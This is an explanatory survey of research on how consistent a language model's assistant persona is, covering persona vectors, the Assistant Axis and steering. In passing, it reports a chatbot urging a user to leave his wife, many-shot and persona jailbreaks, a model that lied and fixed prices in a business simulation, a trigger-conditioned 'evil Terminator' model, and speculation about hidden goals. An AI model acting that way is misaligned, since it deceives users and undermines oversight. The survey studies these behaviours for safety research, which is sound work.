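# Measuring how consistent the assistant persona of a language model is across contexts

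## What the Assistant is, and what it would mean for it to be consistent

Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Without further training, such a network continues a text in the voice of its apparent author, whether that is a preacher giving a sermon or someone arguing on a forum. Developers therefore train it to answer users as one character, which researchers call the Assistant, that is helpful, polite, well informed and open about being an AI. People use the Assistant for homework, long coding sessions and personal conversations, in dozens of languages, and how far its character stays the same across these contexts is an empirical question.

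Doubts about the Assistant's consistency go back to the first chatbot products. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a two-hour conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and a chatbot. Its replies grew steadily stranger, until it said it wanted to hack other computers and advised him to leave his wife. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of what exactly the Assistant is from the question of how reliably a model stays in character as the Assistant.

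### From predicting text to answering as one character

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict how books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Much of this text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what those people want and believe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. The model helped to complete a short story in which Linda wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David, who is secretly after the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. A plausible ending depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know. A persona is any character that a model can voice in this way.

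A pre-trained model can serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a few sample conversations. The model then predicts the Assistant's next line. Developers make this role permanent through post-training, in which they run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters to make accurate and helpful responses more probable and harmful ones less so. They may use human-curated conversations, a reward learned from human ratings, or a written specification of how the Assistant should behave.

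The Assistant character depends heavily on the dialogue format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued the line as if it were a stray field in a programming notebook, adding version numbers instead of writing a poem. The Assistant is therefore something the network produces under certain conditions, so a claim about the Assistant is narrower than a claim about the network.

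### Two accounts of the result

Marks and colleagues set out their theory, the persona selection model, in four steps. First, pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas, and so a range of hypotheses about who the Assistant might be, such as a helpful character, a rude one or a manipulator. Second, each post-training example serves as evidence about the Assistant. If the training response to input *x* is *y*, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *y* gain weight and the rest lose it. Third, the result is still a distribution, so chance and the current conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears. Fourth, the Assistant's behaviour largely determines what the whole system does, so anyone predicting the system should ask what the Assistant would do.

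Marks and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, consistent across contexts. Their example is the many-shot jailbreak, a prompt that opens with a long run of exchanges in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after post-training a refusing Assistant has probability 0.99 and a complying one 0.01, and that each displayed act of compliance is three times as probable if the Assistant is the complying one. Five such exchanges multiply the odds of a complying Assistant by 3⁵ = 243, from 1:99 to 243:99. This raises its probability to about 0.71 without any change to the model's parameters.

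The best support for the persona selection model comes from how training generalises. A language model trained to write insecure code also expressed desires to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. The theory can explain this, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious in general. The same code causes no such broad change when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then just following instructions. These results suggest that an Assistant's traits are linked, so that changing one changes others, but they don't show whether the traits stay the same when the context changes.

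In one awkward case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no sums and that it is knowledgeable, and failed to combine them. That may well be right, but a theory that allows for both a coherent and an incoherent Assistant gives little basis for predicting how consistent the Assistant will be, so its consistency has to be measured.

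The second, older account comes from *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025), and starts from what developers left out. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the essay as describing the Assistant as an underspecified fictional character that post-training never defines coherently, with patterns from descriptions of many different assistants filling the gap. In replies to readers, nostalgebraist wrote that most of the salient qualities of existing assistants, perhaps all, were either chosen by humans early on, possibly without much thought, or arose as models filled in details that nobody had specified. Telling the character that it is a next-word predictor makes the problem worse, because "whatever this character would probably say" doesn't describe a character that hasn't yet been defined.

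Commenters disagreed about how much the gaps matter. One held that post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure than anything in the pre-training text, and so determines which persona the model adopts. Another answered that this pressure acts only on behaviour during training, where many different characters would behave acceptably, including some deceptive ones. The second point is hard to rebut. However strong the pressure is, it can't select between characters that behave alike in every training dialogue, and those characters can still behave differently in situations that training never covered.

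The two accounts are compatible and both imply some variation, but they differ in emphasis. If underspecification is the main cause, the Assistant should vary most on the topics developers wrote least about, such as its own nature, and a fuller description should make it more consistent. A commenter on *the void* suggested roughly this about Claude, which Anthropic trains using a detailed written constitution.

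An underspecified character is not necessarily a random one, however. Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns in most cases, and converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Conversations that began close together moved apart, and each model ended in its own region. Their separation score exceeds 1 for every model, but this is true by construction, because the average squared distance between two clusters includes the spread of each. Two identical clusters would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The repeat runs are better evidence, because the selected models returned to comparable regions with new random seeds. This suggests that each of these models has a recurring manner of conversation, but not whether anything deeper recurs.

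### Two kinds of instrument

Researchers can look for a change of character in the model's text or inside the model. To look inside, they use activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) it processes or generates. They treat each list of activations as a point in a space and look for directions in that space that go with a trait or a persona. A common way to find a direction is to take the average activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that do not.

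Real activations have thousands of entries per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose warm responses average (4, 5) and cold ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the warmth direction at unit length is (0.6, 0.8). The projection measures how far a new response lies along this direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results (a dot product). A response at (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, close to the cold average of 1.4. If a response forty turns later in the same conversation is at (5, 5), its projection is 7.0, past the warm average of 6.4, so the character has drifted toward warmth, at least in its activations.

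Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). If flattery had the direction (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with warmth would be 0.96. A researcher who saw the warmth projection increase could not then say with any confidence whether warmth or flattery had grown.

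Lu and colleagues average activations over all the tokens of a response, usually at a middle layer. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are both directions in activation space. A persona vector tracks a single trait, while the Assistant Axis runs from the average of many assigned roles to the default Assistant. A projection onto one of these directions shows only that it correlates with a behaviour. To test whether the direction causes the behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering, and check whether the behaviour follows.

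The other instrument scores the text. People can do this, but with thousands of responses most researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that labels or scores each response against written criteria. Lu and colleagues gave their model a role to play and had a judge sort the responses into three groups: those that fully take on the role and never mention being an AI, those that show some of the role but still identify as an AI, and those that do not take it on. Judges make errors, which are especially troublesome in work on consistency. If a judge rates the same degree of warmth higher in a conversation about grief than in one about spreadsheets, the scores will show a change in the Assistant that did not happen.

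### What can stay the same, and in what sense

It would be strange to require the Assistant to behave identically in every context. In *Humans Are Voids Too*, a reply to nostalgebraist, Kind (2025) points out that people also speak as several characters, for instance in improvised theatre or when they change how they talk for different company. We still call some people consistent, and we usually mean something more specific than their tone of voice. The Assistant likewise has several features that could stay constant, and testing one is not a reliable way to assess the others.

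The most visible aspect is stated identity, which is what a model says when asked who or what it is. Even this depends on the question. Marks and colleagues reproduce an answer about why humans crave sugar in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", a slip that no direct question about identity would bring out. Register is the manner of an answer, such as whether the model disclaims having preferences or states some. Traits are broader tendencies like warmth, caution or flattery. Values show in which consideration the model puts first when two conflict, such as honesty and a user's feelings. Safety behaviour covers what the model refuses to do and how it responds to a person in danger.

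One of these can easily change without the others. The middle group in Lu and colleagues' scheme keeps its stated identity while its register and some of its traits change. A model may also start talking like a pirate and still refuse the same requests as before, or stop refusing them while still introducing itself as a helpful AI.

"Consistent" also has several senses, which personality psychologists have long distinguished in people. Retest consistency means that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same context. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so some variation is normal, and a difference between contexts means little unless it exceeds the difference between repeats. Average-level consistency means that a trait has the same mean strength in different contexts. Ranking consistency means that the order stays the same across contexts.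 For example, the most flattering of several models in one context is also the most flattering in another, or a single model's strongest trait remains its strongest.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. An LLM judge scores three models' responses from 0 to 10 on two traits in two contexts, and each figure is the mean score over many responses.

| | Flattery: coding help | Flattery: personal advice | Hedging: coding help | Hedging: personal advice |
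|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Model C | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Every model flatters far more when people ask for personal advice than when they ask coding questions, but the ranking of the models stays the same. A study that reported only the correlation between contexts would therefore find perfect consistency and miss the increase, and one that measured flattery only on coding questions would badly underestimate how much people seeking advice get. On hedging, the averages barely change between contexts, but the order of the models flips because their averages are so close that tiny changes can reorder them. The averages also don't show whether a model would behave the same way if retested. Model B's 5.0 could come from responses that all score 5, or from a model that hedges completely half the time and not at all the other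 half.

### Why stability matters for claims about goals

Most evidence about a model's honesty or aims comes from a few test settings, but people rely on the model in many others. The evidence applies to those other settings only if the model has the same dispositions there. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. A model could behave this way even if it answered every trivia question truthfully.

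A model can behave differently across contexts without its disposition changing, though, because a stable disposition can include a condition. Marks and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator. It followed the same rule throughout, and a tester who never mentioned 1984 would have found no inconsistency.

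Arguments about hidden goals also depend on whether the Assistant is consistent. To pursue a hidden goal across many conversations, a model would have to keep that goal from one conversation to the next. If each context produces a somewhat different Assistant, with different values, a scheme that belongs to one of them has no obvious way to continue in the others. If the Assistant's dispositions are stable, such a scheme is at least possible, but tests are also more informative, because what a tester finds in one context is more likely to hold in others.

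This reasoning assumes that the goals belong to the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues leave open. At one extreme, they describe the network as a neutral simulator with no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that switches personas to serve some goal, such as keeping users engaged. The Assistant's traits would then vary between conversations because the mechanism was pursuing the same goal in all of them, so an inconsistent persona would not rule out a constant goal.

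In one experiment in their essay, Marks and colleagues use a prompt in which a user promises to assign one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. The prompt ends before the result, so the network must continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In the printed example, heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favours and tails one that it strongly disfavours. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias towards the favoured task persisted across 50 versions of the prompt, including some with the sides swapped, while the pre-trained version of the network typically stayed near even. Preferences that one would ascribe to the Assistant can therefore affect text outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle where the preferences reside.

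Consistency is also neither good nor bad in itself. A novelist who asks for a convincing villain wants the model's register to change completely, then change back afterwards. Conversely, the model that became malicious after training on insecure code would have scored very well on a test of consistency, to the extent that its malice appeared in every kind of conversation.

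## Reading single character traits from activations

Researchers can easily get text that shows a trait and text that doesn't by having the model act the trait out. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents a method by Runjin Chen and colleagues that does this automatically from only the trait's name and a short description, and produces a persona vector for that trait. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information) in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are far smaller than the leading commercial assistants, as are most of the models in the follow-up work.

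### From a description to a vector

The first step is to write the materials. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who reused the method in *PERSONA*, had a strong language model write five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide for each trait. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation starts. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The questions can be answered with or without showing the trait. For example, one question for evil, from *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), asked what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside.

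The model then answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and researchers keep the other half to test the finished vector. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100. Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 responses, and the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.91 on average. Models don't always follow the prompt, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only coherent answers that showed the intended behaviour.

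For each remaining answer $x$, the researcher averages the activations at layer $\ell$ over all the tokens of the answer, which gives $h_\ell(x)$. If $D^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait and $D^-$ the set that show its opposite, the persona vector is the difference between their means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

In an invented example where activations have three entries, a model told to flatter gives two answers with activations (3, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 2), and the same model told to be frank gives two with activations (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The means are (2, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 1), so the flattery vector, which is the difference between them, is (1, 2, 2). If the model told to flatter also refused once, with activation (4, 1, 1), and the researcher forgot to remove that answer, the vector would become roughly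 (1.67, 1.33, 1.33). The vector would then partly measure refusing, because its largest entry would be the first, where the refusal's activation was high.

The formula gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose one. They usually test a layer by steering with its vector while the model answers the questions kept for testing, and measuring how far the judge's scores move. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten traits. The steered answers scored 71.4 on average at layer 20, against 50.5 to 56.9 at the other four. The choice of layer can determine whether a vector appears to work at all, since steering towards carelessness produced a score of 84.4 at layer 20 but only 17.5 at layer 25. The best layer also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues most often got the best results at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

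The size of activations varies between models and between training stages of the same model. So a projection of 4 onto the sycophancy direction in one model and 6 in another doesn't mean that the second is more sycophantic. Each model needs its own scale, with known examples of the trait and its opposite as reference points.

### Predicting an answer before it begins

Before the model starts writing, a persona vector can help predict whether its answer will show a trait. The researcher projects the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector. In the flattery example, frank answers average 1.67 along this direction and flattering answers average 4.67. If a prompt's final activation is (2, 3, 2), its projection is 4.0, which suggests that the answer will be flattering.

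Anthropic tested this idea by combining various user questions with system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the vector was more active on prompts that led to answers with the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports a similar pattern for system prompts written by a language model to express each trait at five levels, with five prompts per level. Projections rose roughly in line with the level.

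Both experiments vary the trait by writing it into the instructions, which makes it easy for the monitor to detect. The invented figures below show an extreme case of this. A model answers three questions under each of three system prompts, and the judge scores the answers for flattery.

| System prompt | Projections before the answers | Flattery scores of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages flattery | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 1, 7 |
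| Neutral | 5, 6, 7 | 50, 44, 50 |
| Encourages flattery | 9, 10, 11 | 93, 87, 93 |

The correlation between projection and score is 0.97 over all nine answers but exactly zero within each row. This monitor can identify which instruction the model received, but not which of two answers under the same instruction will be more flattering. The overall pattern in Anthropic's experiment is therefore compatible with a much weaker relationship among answers to the same kind of prompt.

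In deployment, the second relationship usually matters more. A company may keep the same system prompt for months, and it can find an instruction to flatter by reading the prompt. It can't easily see a model becoming slightly more flattering over forty turns, or with users who seem upset. Those shifts happen within a row of the table. To show that a vector can detect them, an experimenter would have to keep the system prompt fixed and check whether the projection still predicts the score across questions or turns. The correlation should be lower there for statistical reasons alone, because when the answers barely differ in flattery, random variation and the judge's errors account for more of the difference in scores. Whatever the cause, a lower correlation makes it harder to decide whether a small rise in the projection is real.

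Steering by the same amount along a trait direction can also have different effects in different contexts. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that personality directions were useful for detecting traits, but that their effect as steering vectors depended strongly on context. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the steering. A projection thus measures one influence on the answer, and the words in the context may outweigh it.

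### Training moves the starting point

A monitor also has to be calibrated to what is normal for the model, which changes when developers train it further. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a small dataset of mathematics problems with wrong answers. The resulting models showed more evil, sycophancy and hallucination, although the dataset contained only incorrect mathematics.

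Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how this could work in a footnote to *Where is the Mind?*. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters rather than its activations, but some common techniques can in effect add a constant vector to the activations at every token. If that vector lies along a persona vector, the fine-tuned model behaves exactly as if someone were steering it all the time. In the flattery example, adding the vector (1, 2, 2) once would raise every projection by 3, the vector's length. A frank answer would then move from 1.67 to 4.67, the average for flattery in the old version. The fine-tuned model could be as consistent across contexts as the old version, even though its Assistant persona had changed in all of them.

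Persona vectors can to some extent predict these shifts from the training data. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much further the responses in a dataset lie along a vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts. From a large collection of real conversations, they picked the samples with the largest differences, those with the smallest, and a random set, and trained a model on each. The samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic model. The pattern held even after a language model had filtered out the samples that openly showed the trait, so the vector captured something that the filter had not detected in the text.

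Developers can counteract a shift by steering against the vector after training, but this made the models less capable. Steering *towards* the unwanted trait during training worked better, with little or no loss on a standard knowledge test. Chen and colleagues compare this to a vaccine, since the steering already supplies the trait needed to fit the data, which makes training less likely to build it into the parameters.

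The vectors appear in training long before the Assistant does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them in 17 published checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. A model at this stage doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a malicious or kind character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. In a second model, Apertus-8B, they were present at the earliest published checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training. The vectors may well form sooner, because the method only works once the model writes coherent text.

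Traits became steerable at different times. The evil vector reached its full steering effect early, after about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour could barely be steered in OLMo-3 even at the end of pre-training. The vectors also kept changing direction, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet many of them could still steer the finished chat model. Among the exceptions, evil vectors from most of Apertus's pre-training had almost no effect on its chat version.

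Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that post-training in OLMo-3 weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, mainly during the stage where the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but did not remove either vector. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training chooses among characters the network can already simulate.

### Overlapping traits, and several vectors for one trait

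Vectors extracted for different traits can be correlated. Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five, the personality dimensions psychologists commonly use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They describe the vectors as approximately perpendicular (orthogonal), which would put their cosine similarities near zero, but several of the similarities they report are far from it. The similarity is 0.751 between calm and dependable, which belong to different dimensions, 0.635 between outgoing and careless, and −0.714 between calm and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute these correlations to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable and outgoing people careless. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports correlated Big Five directions, and forcing them to be perpendicular made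 steering substantially weaker.

Steering can still be fairly selective. When Feng and colleagues steered towards nervousness, whose vector has a similarity of 0.601 with the carelessness vector, the nervousness score rose by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. In another test, they fixed the strength of the outgoing vector and varied that of the compassionate vector, and the extraversion score never moved by more than 1.2 points.

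Reading traits is harder than steering them. With a similarity of 0.6 between the careless and anxious vectors, someone measuring only the careless vector could report a marked loss of care in a model that had mainly become anxious. Tracking several related traits at once and also scoring the model's answers helps prevent this mistake.

One trait can also have several vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited evil from OLMo-3 with descriptions of a character, in everyday dialogues and in short stories. Any two of the three resulting vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector increased the average evil score in all three kinds of text. Replacing the judge with a different language model changed the vectors far less, and the two versions of each trait's vector had a similarity of 0.93 or more. The vectors for evil seemed to capture different sides of it. Steering with the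 description vector more often produced attacks out of wounded pride, while the dialogue vector more often led to harm in the name of an ideal.

This makes it hard to compare a trait across contexts. Suppose a researcher builds a vector for malice from question-and-answer sessions and then applies it to fiction. A lower projection in fiction might mean that the model has become less malicious, or that its malice takes a form the vector captures poorly. The researcher can't tell which from the projection alone.

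*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows why testing which vectors steer a model can't, in general, determine which one is right. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ to the activations changes the model's output by $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If adding some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically.

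Two vectors that have the same effect when added can still give different readings, so a vector can pass every steering test and still give misleading readings. Suppose that the output depends only on the first of two activations. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 1), but an activation at (1, 5) has a projection of 1 on (1, 0) and about 4.2 on (1, 1).

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on five traits in two models. Adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector barely changed its effect. Two vectors for sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extracted by different methods, had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The algebra doesn't depend on that case, and I give it less weight because two vectors also have similar effects when neither changes the text much.

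### From a direction to a stable trait

Even if steering a network along a direction for sycophancy makes its answers sycophantic, the Assistant may not have a stable degree of sycophancy. The results of Zeng and colleagues show why. They examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, from empathy in a clinician to resourcefulness in an agent. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 and strong steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points.

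In Qwen3-8B, 28 of the 53 traits were steerable, meaning they had a working direction for behaviour that the model didn't strongly show by default, and 24 were natural. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy were among the steerable traits that grew most. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 traits were steerable and 29 natural. These counts are approximate because gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it graded its own answers, and because the study had no control with random vectors.

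Conversely, a trait can be strong even when steering with its vector seems to have almost no effect. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 93.5 for dependability without steering and 93.7 with it, because the score had hardly any room to rise. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the score to 68.9. The increase from steering is therefore a poor measure of how strong the trait already is in the model.

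The way researchers make the vectors explains much of this. They come from answers a model gave when told to be evil or kind, so they capture the difference between two performances. An actor who can play both a villain and a saint has shown that they understand both roles, but we would have to watch them offstage to learn about their own character. In OLMo-3, the evil direction existed even before post-training had produced an Assistant that could be evil or kind.

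Beckmann and Butlin distinguish three hypotheses that are easy to confuse. The first, which they consider well supported, is that single directions shape behaviour in most contexts. The second is that these directions together form a space, in which a model's overall profile is a position. The third is that this space contains stable regions, each corresponding to a recognisable persona. Only the third is about stability, because the first two could be true of a model whose position was different in every conversation.

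Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default Assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil persona, the direction became strongly active for phishing; it still tracked how much the model liked a task, but the model's preference had reversed.

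To show that a trait is stable, a researcher would have to measure where the Assistant sits along the trait's direction and how far it moves across contexts. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for measuring the position, which compares a model's activations under a neutral prompt with those under prompts for each end of a Big Five trait. But a neutral prompt is only one context, so the researcher would have to repeat the measurement with other system prompts, late in long conversations and in other languages, and compare the differences with the ordinary variation between repeats. Doing this trait by trait quickly becomes unwieldy. Lu and colleagues, who extracted vectors for 240 traits, therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a large set of vectors varies most.

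## The Assistant Axis: how it is built and what it controls

Trait vectors describe a character one trait at a time. To find out whether a model is still speaking as the Assistant, Lu and colleagues also studied whole characters. They had models play several hundred characters, recorded the activations, and checked where the default Assistant's activations fall among them. The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters).

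### From 275 characters to a space of personas

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles. These include occupations such as editor and lawyer, human types such as gamer and hermit, and nonhuman characters such as ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default Assistant, the models answered the same 240 questions five more times, four times with system prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and once with no system prompt.

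After the judge sorted the responses into full, partial and no role-play, Lu and colleagues discarded those with no role-play. They averaged the activations for the other two groups separately, as long as a group contained at least ten responses. One role can therefore produce two role vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This procedure produced 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Some vectors may be much noisier than others, because one could come from ten responses and another from over a thousand.

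Principal component analysis first subtracts the average role vector from each role vector. The first component is the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. Four components explain 70% of the variance among role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. At most nineteen numbers therefore describe most of the variation among characters in these models, although the activations have thousands of entries.

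These components matter less in ordinary chat. Lu and colleagues found that they explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations. Most of the variance therefore comes from something else, probably topic and sentence structure, though it could include persona differences that these roles don't reveal.

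### Where the default Assistant sits

The first component runs from characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The three models agree closely on this component, and the roles' alignment with it correlates above 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement is weaker for later components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective characters such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, and it correlates at 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component runs from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the other two is below 0.61.

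The components were computed from the role vectors alone, so the default Assistant's position on them was not fixed in advance. Lu and colleagues scaled each component from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the ends. On the first component, the Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the next nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint. An analysis of their 240 trait vectors gave a similar first component, running from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

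The three Assistants are still different characters. Gemma's is most similar to traits like calm and methodical, while Llama's is closer to strategic, patient and diplomatic. They share a position on the first component in the sense that each is far from roles like bard and ghost in its own model.

Lu and colleagues did not use the first component itself as the Assistant Axis. They took the mean activation of the default Assistant and subtracted the mean of all role vectors from full role-play. If $d_\ell$ is the default activation at layer $\ell$, $R$ is the set of fully played roles and $v_\ell(r)$ is the vector for role $r$, the axis is

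$$a_\ell = d_\ell - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} v_\ell(r)$$

This axis and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. A made-up example with three entries per activation shows how the two can differ.

| | Activation | Projection on first component | Projection on axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | (8, 4, 0) | 8 | 6.4 |
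| Tutor | (8, 2, 0) | 8 | 6.4 |
| Ghost | (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hermit | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Default Assistant | (8, 3, 3) | 8 | 8.2 |

The roles differ most in their first entry, so the first component is (1, 0, 0). Their mean is (4, 3, 0), and subtracting it from the Assistant's activation gives an axis of (4, 0, 3), or (0.8, 0, 0.6) at unit length. The cosine similarity between the axis and the first component is 0.8. The first component leaves out the third entry because all the roles have the same value there, but the axis includes it because the Assistant's value is different.

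In a real model, the third entry could stand for anything that the default answers share and the role-play lacks. For example, the judge counts a response as full role-play only if it never mentions being an AI, so the axis may partly measure whether the model mentions this. A drop in the projection could then mean that the model's character has changed, or only that it has stopped mentioning that it is an AI.

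Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector because the first component doesn't have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their main models, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component. The abstract of the first version of their paper calls the axis the leading component of persona space. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version uses a safer description, calling it only an axis in activation space.

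### Steering the chat models

To test whether the axis affects identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually accept such a role while still calling themselves an AI. They tested each role with four system prompts and five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you role-playing?". They steered the model by different amounts along the axis, and a judge decided whether each answer came from the Assistant or from a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

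Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity, but the kind of identity varied by model. Qwen tended to invent a human life. When prompted to be an economist, the unsteered model said that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it, while the steered one claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical, poetic style, whatever the assigned role. A steered Gemma told to be a judge described itself as a gavel and a scale of justice.

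I think the style at the far end of the axis comes partly from the list of roles, because that end is an average over every fully played character, and many of them are ghosts, bards and prophets. A list of only occupations might well have produced a different far end. The test also mostly measures what the model says it is, because all five questions are about its identity. It can't show whether a model that calls itself Alex Carter, as Qwen did when steered in the debugger role, is less honest or careful than one that calls itself Qwen.

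The second test covers safety behaviour. Lu and colleagues used an existing set of jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests, and sampled 1,100 character-question pairs across 44 categories of harm. Depending on the model, the rate of harmful answers was between 0.5% and 4.5% without the character and between 65.3% and 88.5% with it. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

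Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models, because the steered models mostly still responded to the question with a harmless answer. In several of the published Qwen examples, this answer is generic workplace advice with little connection to the question. Some of the improvement may come from answers that no longer address the request, which a harm judge would not distinguish from relevant harmless answers. Steering away from the Assistant raised the harmful rate slightly, but this is weak evidence about that direction because the rate was already high and strong steering made the text worse.

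Steering with the first component had similar effects on both identity and harm. In the invented example, this suggests that the third entry is not needed for the effects, and that much of them comes from the difference between reviewers and ghosts. Lu and colleagues also use the axis to track a model's projection during a conversation, and use activation capping to keep that projection above a minimum.

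### The axis before post-training

A model that has only been pre-trained has no Assistant to measure, so Lu and colleagues looked for the axis indirectly. They fed role-play written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B into the pre-trained version and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, and the two versions' vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99. This shows that both versions represent the chat version's text in nearly the same way, but not that the pre-trained version would produce these characters by itself.

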